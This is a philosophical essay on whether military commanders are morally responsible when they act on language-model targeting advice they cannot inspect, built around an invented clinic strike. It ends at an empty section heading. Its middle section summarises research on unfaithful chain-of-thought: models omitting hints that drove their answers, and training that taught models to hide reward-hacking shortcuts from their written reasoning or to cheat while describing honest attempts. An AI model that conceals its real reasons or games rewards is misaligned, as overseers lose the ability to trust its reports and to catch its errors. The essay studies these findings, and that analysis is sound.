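# Moral Responsibility of Commanders Who Act on Language-Model Advice They Cannot Inspect

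## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People are morally responsible for an act when others may rightly ask them to account for it, and may praise or blame them for it. Commanders have always carried this responsibility for orders they based on the word of a scout, an intelligence officer or an ally. Since about 2024, some of the advice that reaches them has come from large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. Nobody at a headquarters can inspect such a model to see what produced a particular recommendation. Its output is therefore opaque advice, meaning advice whose real grounds the recipient cannot examine, even if it comes with stated reasons. When a commander acts on opaque advice and the result is terrible, does the moral responsibility stay with her, shrink, or spread to other people?

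### The clinic

In an invented case, a brigade commander in charge of several thousand soldiers is fighting for a town. A language model approved by her army recommends a missile strike on a two-storey building. According to the recommendation, the building is an enemy command post, and the officers inside will probably have moved after twenty minutes. The accompanying explanation is as fluent as a good staff officer's, and cites heavy radio traffic, vehicles with aerials arriving at all hours, a large generator and a guard at the gate. The commander cannot see how the model produced the recommendation, or whether the stated reasons played any part in it. She approves the strike. The building is a clinic with its own generator, and the vehicles with aerials are ambulances. The missile kills patients and nurses.

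Such a scene is realistic in late 2026. The best-documented system of the kind is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, the software combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map (the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources in 2024). Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike each one. Language models, added later, let officers ask questions in plain language, find patterns across thousands of detections, and draft courses of action, which are possible plans put to a commander for decision. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the combined system can also sort targets into lists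 and rank them by strategic importance. An officer can then order the strike from the same screen.

Military use of decision-support systems has spread quickly. The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that Ukraine and Israel have adopted their own decision-support systems and that China is experimenting with them.

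Officially, a human always approves the strike. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. The Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, also insisted that commanders remain in charge of every decision when it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. It is less certain how meaningful this approval is. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces struck some 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a Pentagon figure cited by Harper. That is about one every four minutes, but many officers shared the work, so we can infer little from the average about how long anyone looked at a given target. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans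 can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

It is also unclear how much of the targeting came from a language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the US command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS makes the weaker claim that Maven as a whole, including its image recognition, helped strike them. The commander in the invented case relies on the language model more directly than any real commander is publicly known to have done.

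### What "responsible" can mean

Was she responsible for the deaths at the clinic? The word has several meanings here, and they come apart.

She certainly helped cause the deaths. So did the crew that launched the missile and the driver who delivered it that morning, yet hardly anyone would say the driver must answer for the deaths. Whether someone caused a harm is a matter of physical and social fact, and it does little by itself to establish whether they are morally responsible.

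Responsibility can also mean having to answer for the harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, an early essay on machines that learn, says that a person who is responsible in this sense should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. The commander owes the nurses' families such an answer, but the opacity of the advice limits what she can tell them. She can say that the model recommended the strike and that its explanation seemed sound to her, but not why the model recommended it.

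Blameworthiness, or deserving blame, depends on how good that answer is. If she did everything anyone could fairly ask of her, she has answered for the deaths and does not deserve blame for them. But if she had approved the strike without reading anything and the missile had failed to explode, she would still deserve blame for how she decided, even though she would have harmed nobody.

People can owe repair for harm that nobody blames them for. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and each signal takes twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society pays, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance. Similarly, an army might owe the town a new clinic and the families compensation even if no officer did wrong. The commander may also owe something, perhaps an apology or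 a warning to other brigades that use the model.

Armies use "responsible" in another sense when they say that a commander is responsible for everything her unit does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this kind of responsibility, a duty attached to a position, from the accountability that makes praise or blame fitting. The military doctrine is a good reason to question the commander first, but her rank alone does not show that she deserves blame.

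### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on praise and blame. The control condition requires that a person had enough freedom and ability to act otherwise, or to respond to reasons. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, certain things about what she was doing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with an accident in a gym. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John pressed the button freely but thought it was a light switch, he seems to fail the epistemic condition, and blaming him seems inappropriate. If somebody instead shoved his hand against the button, he fails the control condition, even if he knew what the button did.

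The encyclopedia's article gives four candidates for what John must be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him. The clinic commander would meet most of these requirements. She knows that she is ordering a missile into a building with people in it, that killing patients would be a grave wrong, and that she could refuse. But she does not meet the first, because she believes she is striking a command post and does not know that she is striking a clinic, which is the description of her act that matters morally.

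Unlike John, who doesn't suspect that the button might hurt anyone, she knows, or ought to, that the model's recommendations are sometimes wrong and that a wrong one can kill civilians. Philosophers disagree about whether this general awareness is enough to meet the epistemic condition for responsibility. Some hold that a person must foresee the specific kind of harm that follows, while others require only the belief that someone might get hurt. By the second standard, she comes much closer than John to meeting the condition, and so to being open to blame.

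Ignorance does not always excuse a person, either. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not fully excuse him. They call this culpable ignorance, and explain his blame by tracing it to the earlier fault of throwing the booklet away.

The control condition looks simpler in the commander's case because nobody forces her decision, but she has only twenty minutes, and a headquarters organised around speed may leave her fewer real options than her rank suggests. The two conditions also overlap, because a person who cannot find out what a machine is doing has, in an important sense, less control over what she does with it. The best-known argument about machines and responsibility is based on this idea.

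### Machines that act without a human decision

Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. They hold the operator responsible for what happens when a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. The manual in effect gives the operator control, because she can use it to predict what the machine will do.

Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias gives another Mars example, this time with a vehicle that steers itself. It stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It too falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sensible and the code correct, and that the choice of route depended on what the vehicle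 recorded on Mars. Inspection will not help much either, because a neural network does not store what it has learned as a list of rules that someone could read and correct. Engineers can only try inputs and observe the outputs. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's behaviour to take responsibility for it fairly. He calls this a responsibility gap, in which someone seemingly should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

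Sparrow applies the argument to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine chose to do this, without any malfunction or confusion about orders. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible and rejects each candidate. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict the choices of a system designed to make its own. A gunner is responsible for firing a shell that lands off target, but a shell does not choose its target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, Sparrow argues, the less fair it is to hold the officer who sent it responsible. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it or, he infers, hold it responsible. He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their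 commanders to control them but understand too little to answer for what they do. Since he thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to assign responsibility for what such weapons do. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that autonomous systems must produce a responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument also has an internal weakness, because it depends on a strong kind of machine autonomy, more than mere unpredictability. He concedes that the sense in which the weapon "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious, and without that autonomy the officer's position seems much like the gunner's.

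### When a human does decide

The clinic commander is in a different position from Sparrow's officer, who sent out a weapon that later chose its own target. The commander chose the target herself, at a known time and place, and had the power to refuse. She clearly made the decision, but how good it was is in doubt.

Matthias and Sparrow both saw this kind of case but said little about it. In a footnote on a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias remarks that a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he sets the idea aside because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. Sparrow grants that human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term, though he expects the speed of battle to remove the human from the decision. He also notes that a version of the problem remains when a fighter pilot has the last word but relies on a computer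 to tell friend from foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer is wrong, but doesn't answer.

The fact that the pilot decided is not enough to show that the pilot is responsible. Matthias says that people cannot really supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. The commander's model has both advantages over her. Klare quotes an analyst who fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality". If a commander had no way to test the advice, no time to think and no real chance to refuse, her signature would add very little, and something like the responsibility gap would return even though a human had approved the decision.

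Most cases will presumably be less extreme. One commander glances at the screen and approves. Another, with the same recommendation, spends fifteen of her twenty minutes on the radio to a patrol that can see the building, hears nothing to make her doubt, and approves too. The same clinic burns. Both women decided, and both have to answer for it, but it is hard to believe that they deserve the same blame. Anyone who wants to say why must look at how each of them came to rely on the advice, which means answering these questions in turn:

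1. What could the commander check? She cannot inspect the model, but she may be able to test its claim about the building.
2. Given what she could and could not check, was it reasonable to rely on the recommendation? People act on advice they cannot verify every day, often rightly.
3. Does her ignorance excuse her, or is it her own fault that she did not know?
4. Could she have refused, or at least delayed, given the time she had and what her superiors expected?
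5. Does it clear her that her army had approved the model for use?
6. Who else shares the responsibility, among the people who built, bought, tested and supplied the system with data? With so many contributors it may be difficult to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

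## What a commander can and cannot check in a language model's advice

The commander has twenty minutes to test the recommendation before she approves the strike on the clinic. She might want to know how the model computed its answer, what data it drew on, what the real reasons for its recommendation were, and how often it is wrong about buildings like this one. People often call the model a black box, which lumps these four questions together. The obstacles to answering each one are different, and an army could remove some of them fairly easily.

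### What she cannot see, and why

Nobody can read a language model's computation to learn how it reached its advice, because the model is a neural network of the kind Matthias described. Its builders can print out every number it computes and still not know why it recommended a strike. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes systems with too many parts for a person to follow from those, such as deep neural networks, that may be impossible to understand even in principle. A commander is equally unable to inspect either kind.

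Researchers have tools that translate these numbers, called activations, into words or recognisable concepts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three of these tools help to explain what a model does. They showed a strong model the transcript of another model's odd behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The models studied were fairly small, and the same tools have helped to find quirks that researchers had planted in models. But a headquarters could not rely on them today to find out why a model picked a certain building.

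The main obstacle to checking the data is secrecy. Developers say little about their training material. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, for instance, describes it only in broad categories such as web documents, code and video. Intellectual property rights usually prevent customers from taking commercial software apart to learn more (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023). But a full list of the training data would hardly help the commander. She needs to know which drone pass, intercept or old map entry the recommendation rests on, and her own army holds that information. She may be unable to see it because the source is classified above her clearance, the software doesn't display it, or she has no time to open the files. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box effect", in which military secrecy adds to the opacity of the system itself. The article concerns outsiders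 who want to verify what an army does, but secrecy inside an army can leave a commander in much the same position.

By the real reasons for a recommendation I mean nothing mysterious: they are the features of the input that made the difference to it.

Anyone who can edit the input can look for the causes of a model's answer by changing one feature and asking again. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma, a small Google model, had to explain a computer program that produces random numbers. It misstated the range of the numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused it. A brigade's staff could likewise delete the generator from the file on the building and see whether the model still recommends a strike. A full investigation,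 with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost the researchers one or two dollars. The obstacle is therefore mostly time, though the software may also prevent staff from editing the inputs. Investigators can also test only the causes that occur to them.

People can measure how often the model is wrong about such buildings even if they cannot see how it works. To do so, they have to collect past recommendations of this kind and find out what the buildings really were, which may never happen in war. If the army or the supplier has done this work, they may keep the error rate secret. Tests before purchase are only a partial substitute. Biewer and colleagues recall the diesel scandal, in which manufacturers programmed cars to clean their exhaust properly under official test conditions and not elsewhere. Even if the supplier does not cheat, a model that does well on a fixed set of test cases may do worse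 in an unfamiliar town.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of real ones

The commander can read the model's explanation, which mentions the radio traffic, aerials, generator and guard, but she cannot assume that it reports how the model arrived at its recommendation. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by adding words that its training made likely. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation mentions the factors that led to the recommendation.

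Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They cannot observe this directly, so they often ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises the best-known results, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also describes mathematics problems in which a model writes down a mistaken step and still reaches the right answer, so something other than the written steps must have contributed to the answer.

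In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 12 models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These percentages depend a good deal on method, so none of them can be taken as the general rate at which models disclose their reasons. Grading the same cases a second way gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its result in the earlier experiment, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

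Two of the results matter more to a commander than the average. The reasoning acknowledged a hint about a professor's opinion in only 53.9% of cases, and a hint about the model's own earlier answer in 35.5%. A headquarters can give a model similar hints, since the file on a building may already contain a senior officer's suspicion or last week's assessment.

How much she can check also depends on which text she reads. Many models write a long working text before the shorter answer meant for the user. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 influenced answers and found that in 55.4% of cases the working text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. A commander who sees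 only the finished recommendation is therefore reading the less informative text, and her army could improve her position a little just by giving her staff the working text.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in leading models without them. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) used eight models and 200 factual questions to compare the reasoning a model wrote for opposite answers to the same question, after removing superficial framing phrases. These texts were about 96% as similar to each other as texts that supported the same answer. This suggests that much of an explanation is background knowledge that would have appeared whichever answer the model gave. Most of the commander's paragraph about the building might also have appeared with a recommendation to leave it alone. The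 result does not show that the reasoning was irrelevant, because a similarity score can easily miss the one sentence that decided the answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during scoring. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly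 constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. An army that rewarded a model for explanations its officers liked could plausibly cause the same problem unintentionally.

Factors other than a penalty on the reasoning may also make it misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, models learned to cheat on their tasks while their reasoning described real attempts to solve them.

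Some researchers think that hint experiments make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a simple search for the hint's words can mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. This could well apply to some military advice. A model may need to write out its steps to combine a dozen intercepts, times and routes. But it probably needs no written steps to match a building to a familiar pattern, and the commander can't easily tell which of the two it did.

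### What remains checkable

The commander can check the explanation's claims about the building even if the explanation is a poor guide to why the model recommended the strike. For example, she can check whether a guard stands at the gate without knowing whether the guard influenced the model.

In the invented case the claims are true, since ambulance crews use radios too and somebody has posted a guard at the clinic. But these facts fit a clinic about as well as a command post, so a commander learns very little by confirming them. She has to ask what would look different if the model were mistaken. The careful commander spent fifteen minutes on the radio to a patrol and heard nothing to make her doubt, but what she heard depended on what she asked. If she asked whether the vehicles had aerials, the patrol would have said yes. She could have thought to ask who was getting out of them without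 knowing anything about language models, and she might then have heard about stretchers.

A commander can check how old the data are and where they came from. This takes seconds if the software displays a date and source beside each claim, but she may not have time if it doesn't. Dates are especially important with a language model, because its summary can combine a report from this morning with one from two years ago and state both in the present tense with equal confidence.

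The best test is an independent check, one that uses neither the data nor the system behind the recommendation. A patrol's report would qualify, as would the assessment of an analyst who studies new drone footage without knowing what the model recommended. Asking the model again does not provide an independent check, and neither does asking a second model that reads the same files. Two human reports can also fail to be independent if both rely on the same informant. When no independent source is available, the commander knows that she is relying on the model alone, which is relevant to whether she should strike.

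Her staff can do other checks in advance. Biewer and colleagues imagine a university employee who must catch unfair scores that a computer gives to applicants. Checking every case by hand is slow and error-prone, so they propose a monitor that raises an alarm when similar inputs produce outputs that differ too much. The monitor doesn't need access to the system's inner workings. A brigade could try something comparable by giving the model files on known clinics and counting how many it labels as command posts.

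### A staff officer's thinking is hidden too

Hidden computation cannot by itself make a language model's advice a special moral problem, because a commander cannot inspect a human adviser's brain either. If a captain on her staff recommends a strike, his explanation might also be a rationalisation, since people often misreport their own motives.

The commander can question the captain, who may remember what he looked at, admit that he never saw the gate, or go and find out. A language model will also answer follow-up questions, but its answers about itself are less useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained other models to make the same predictions from the same data. The other models did just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own output. This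 limits what the commander can find out by asking, and so bears on her responsibility. She can still usefully ask the model which report mentions the guard, because she can open the report and check.

The commander and the captain also learned the same rules about medical buildings, and she has a fair idea of the mistakes a tired officer makes. But little in her experience would lead her to expect a language model to make an error that disappears when someone renames two quantities. If her army never taught her about such errors, that affects whether anyone can fairly expect her to notice them.

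The captain's reputation bears on responsibility only indirectly, by giving the commander evidence that he is usually right and giving him a motive to be careful. A model can also have a track record, and if that record is good enough, the model's lack of a career to protect hardly matters to the commander's decision.

That the captain can be blamed seems to me the least relevant difference to her own case.

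If the captain who advised the commander was careless, he shares the blame for the deaths, and the families have another person to question. A model can neither share the blame nor answer to the families. This affects who else must answer for the deaths, but not what the commander knew or could have done. The model's inability to bear the captain's share of the blame does not by itself mean that she must bear it as well as her own.

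### The argument that she becomes an instrument

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, see a more fundamental difference between the two advisers. In their view, moral duties hold between beings who can share reasons and could imagine changing places, as a bank employee and a loan applicant can, and a machine cannot take part in this. They also argue that a person acts as an agent only when she knows the reasons for her act and adopts them as her own. The bank employee does so when she grants a loan because the applicant earns enough to repay it. Someone who approves an opaque recommendation doesn't know the reasons behind it and can say only that "the AI said so". Brand and Nannini conclude that she is no longer exercising her own agency and has become an instrument of the system.

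This fits the commander who glances at the screen and approves, but it is too strong as a claim about everyone who acts on opaque advice. A patient may know nothing about a drug's chemistry and still have her own reason to take it, namely that the doctor who prescribed it is usually right. Brand and Nannini could reply that the doctor, unlike a machine, is a fellow human who can share reasons. That may explain why a machine cannot owe the patient anything, but it doesn't show that relying on a dependable machine is unreasonable. The commander who questions the patrol also has reasons that did not come from the model.

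Even where the description fits, it does not excuse the commander. Nobody physically forced her to act. She could have refused but chose to defer to the model's output, which looks more like a fault than a loss of responsibility.

Brand and Nannini propose explaining the system's reasons to the operator, who can then adopt or reject them. They concede that this works only if the explanations are truthful. A language model's explanation could list the radio traffic and the generator when the recommendation actually depended on an old map label. If the commander sincerely adopted the listed reasons, she would be acting on reasons of her own, as Brand and Nannini require, but she would be mistaken about why the model advised her to strike.

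### Should armies require explainable systems?

Wood notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon have both named explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Requiring systems to explain why they recommend a target would give officers a chance to notice a bad reason before anyone dies, and would let investigators find out afterwards what went wrong. Fairness is another reason to require it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that a person's responsibility for a system should match her ability and authority to control it. An army seems to violate this principle if it gives a commander advice she cannot examine and then holds her fully responsible for it.

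Their account, however, requires proper moral and technical understanding from at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it, and that person need not be the commander. Wood similarly thinks explanations mainly help designers and people who investigate faults. He argues that soldiers need to predict when a system will work or fail, which they can learn by training with it. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles, and points out that nobody can foresee exactly what a human soldier will do in an unknown tunnel either.

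Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. He describes an image-recognition system that explained its answers by highlighting regions of a photograph. The highlights explaining why the picture showed a husky looked much the same as those explaining why it showed a flute. Short explanations may leave out the factor that matters, and long ones take time soldiers don't have. Worse, an officer who receives a plausible explanation may think she needs no special training with the system. Wood warns only against expecting too much of explainable AI and does not oppose it as such.

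The experiments on language models support Wood's warning, since the models explain their answers in fluent prose rather than by highlighting a photograph, and often omit what determined the answer. The experiments give less support to his alternative. Wood wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, many of which do one job under fairly clear conditions, so a crew can learn their limits. A language model takes any question in any wording, and changing two names took Gemma from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. Even months of practice might not prepare an officer for such sudden changes in reliability.

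*Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that armies already have trouble keeping their commitments to ensure that commanders understand their systems, because of the nature of the technology, the use of off-the-shelf products and unclear guidance. The guidance often doesn't specify how well a commander must understand a system.

Every language model can already write an explanation of its advice, so a rule requiring one would be easy to satisfy. If the rule required the true explanation, it would exclude language models from targeting, at least with present tools. Some people would welcome that, and they have a strong case if no independent check is possible. Short of a ban, an army could require the source and date of each report, the model's working text, and a way to remove a report and ask again, all of which it already knows how to supply. Designers and buyers would do most of this work. *Ensuring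 the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) argues that armies must provide for human agency from before a system's development until the review after its use. If they did, the commander still could not see how the model works, but she would find it much harder to claim that she had no way to check its advice.

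## When it is reasonable to rely on advice without seeing its grounds

Even a commander with good patrols will sometimes have to act on a recommendation that she cannot verify in time. Doing so is not automatically careless. Everyone relies on mechanics, doctors and weather forecasters without seeing what their advice rests on. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when this is reasonable, but they had human experts in mind, and parts of their account fit language models badly.

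### Believing on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could not gather the evidence for all his beliefs in a lifetime, and he doubts that he could even follow some of it, such as the evidence for relativity. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose a doctor has good reasons to believe something about a patient's heart, and the patient has none of his own. Hardwig thinks it is rational for the patient to believe it too if he has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons, even if he would not understand her reasons if she explained them.

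Hardwig also thinks that a person who insisted on working everything out for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. The patient may raise objections, but he has to let the doctor judge whether they are any good. He can rationally refuse to defer if he has reason to think she is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. And if he has no way to find out who the experts are, he cannot rationally defer to anyone.

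Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. A brigade's intelligence staff works similarly, and a commander who demanded to see the grounds for everything they told her could not issue orders in time.

Advice from a language model raises a problem about where the chain of trust ends. Hardwig says it must end with someone who has the evidence, because a patient's reasons for trusting a doctor show only that the doctor knows what she is talking about. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes that reason, arguing that a good reason to trust an expert is itself evidence for what the expert says. On either view, the patient's belief depends on the doctor having done her work. When a captain recommends a strike, the chain ends with him or with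 an analyst who studied the footage. When a model recommends one, people and sensors have supplied the footage and intercepts, but perhaps no person concluded from them that the target was a command post. The model made that inference, and nobody can say on what grounds.

Testers who have compared many of the model's past recommendations with what the buildings turned out to be have evidence about the model's reliability, though none about this building. The commander may then have good reasons to believe that the testers have good reasons to trust recommendations of this kind. Whether her reliance is rational in Hardwig's sense therefore depends largely on whether somebody did this testing and whether she knows the results.

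### The evidence a layperson can go by

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. The commander faces a similar choice whenever the model and her intelligence officer disagree.

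The commander can read the model's arguments, but they help her less than a human expert's would. Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot judge an expert's premises, or whether they support the conclusion, but can still watch how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound polished without knowing the subject. A language model is about equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong, and its stated reasons may have played no part in producing the recommendation, so the commander can learn almost nothing from its polish.

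Commanders can easily obtain agreement from other advisers and give it too much weight. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no support beyond his own opinion. A second language model that reads the same files may likewise add nothing to the first model's advice.

The army's approval of the model works like a credential. It tells the commander that people who know more about such systems than she does were satisfied with it, which is worth something, but how much depends on what they tested. If they tested whether the model summarises reports accurately, their approval says little about whether it can tell a command post from a clinic. (Whether the approval also clears her of blame is a separate question.)

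Interests and biases matter in judging a model's advice because the company that sells the model has money at stake. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A commander who is told that a model is 95% accurate should therefore ask who measured its accuracy.

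Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can check some of the expert's past answers even without being able to judge the subject, because some questions become easier to answer with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. A novice who finds that someone's predictions keep coming true can infer that the person knows something about the subject.

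Advice about a target is much harder to check afterward than a prediction of an eclipse. After a strike, the building may be rubble in territory the army doesn't hold. If the commander rejects a recommendation, usually nobody finds out whether she was right. The cases that are investigated may also be unrepresentative, because an army is more likely to investigate a strike that relatives or journalists have complained about.

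Instead of judging the adviser, a commander can assess the question herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's approach, contrasts the two and describes the second as extremely unpromising for a novice, because the experts have the advantage of training. Here the commander is better placed than Hardwig was with relativity theory, because it doesn't take years of training to see stretchers coming out of an ambulance. The usual argument for deferring to experts is therefore weaker in her case, at least when she has someone near enough to look.

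### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers think a good enough track record is sufficient to justify believing an opaque system's output. The view is a form of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Jongsma are its best-known defenders for medical AI. Sailors were right to steer by the compass for centuries before anyone could explain why it pointed north. They also learned from experience that nearby iron deflects the needle, so they knew when to distrust the compass without understanding how it worked.

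Concern for the people a strike might harm also supports reliabilism. Suppose that a brigade's officers misidentify one building in ten and the model one in twenty. A commander who relied on her officers because she could not see the model's reasons would hit twice as many wrong buildings, and her officers' ability to explain their judgments would not lessen the harm to the people inside.

Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, objects to this sort of trust. She asks the reader to imagine deciding whether to adopt an animal that might be a dog or a wolf. You cannot see the animal. You have only the output of a program, the "Best Classification System Ever", which gives a percentage for "dog" based on a photograph. The program has a high reported success rate, but you don't know that all the pictures of wolves used to build it had snow in the background, and that it classifies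 an animal as a wolf when it detects snow. If the photograph shows a wolf on grass, the program may classify it as a dog, and you may bring a wolf home to your children.

Babushkina thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to who deserves blame after something goes wrong. Someone who thinks only about blame may be ready to accept it for a bad decision while doing nothing to avoid making one. A responsible person asks beforehand how she can make sure that she does not adopt a wolf. For Babushkina, this creates an obligation to evaluate one's reasons. Adopting the animal is acceptable if it is a dog, but you only believe that it is a dog, and your belief rests on the program's output. You therefore have to ask whether the output is a good reason for the belief. If it isn't, you do not yet know enough to decide. To justify your decision afterwards, you would have to show that the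 program deserved your trust. Saying that you thought the animal was a dog, or explaining what led you to trust the program, would not be enough.

She doubts that any such output is a good reason by itself. The program matches one batch of data against the pattern in another and does not aim at truth, so she says that a correct belief based on it is largely luck. She concludes that nobody should use AI in decisions without some additional way of checking the truth, and that anyone who lacks one should either hold off or accept that they are taking a moral risk.

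Babushkina goes too far in comparing the program with sources that give some reason for belief without being reliable, such as a random passer-by or a coin flip. A coin comes up heads as often for wolves as for dogs, whereas the output of a classifier that has correctly labelled thousands of varied photographs is evidence about the animal. The snow example also does not show that a track record is worthless. A reliabilist can reply that the program never had a good record with wolves on grass, and that its sellers quoted a figure for a different sort of picture.

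Nobody thought to record whether the photographs showed snow. Testers can sort a record only by features that someone noticed and wrote down, and a commander can't ask for the error rate on a kind of case that hasn't occurred to her. Testing the program on fresh photographs from the place where people will use it would help, because wolves on grass would then show up as errors even if nobody had guessed why. In a war, such a test becomes less useful over time, because the enemy changes its habits, a clinic moves into an empty office, and last month's sample no longer resembles this month's town. This is a good argument for examining the case itself whenever one can, and a reliabilist has no reason to object to it.

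The two views are closer than they first appear, since Babushkina does not ask the decision-maker to understand the program's inner workings. A track record on relevant cases, together with an independent check, would mostly meet her demand. The views still differ on advice that nobody can check. Her rule that AI should never be used without extra validation seems too strict for a recommendation about where to park the fuel trucks, though it is much easier to accept for a missile strike.

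### A worked example

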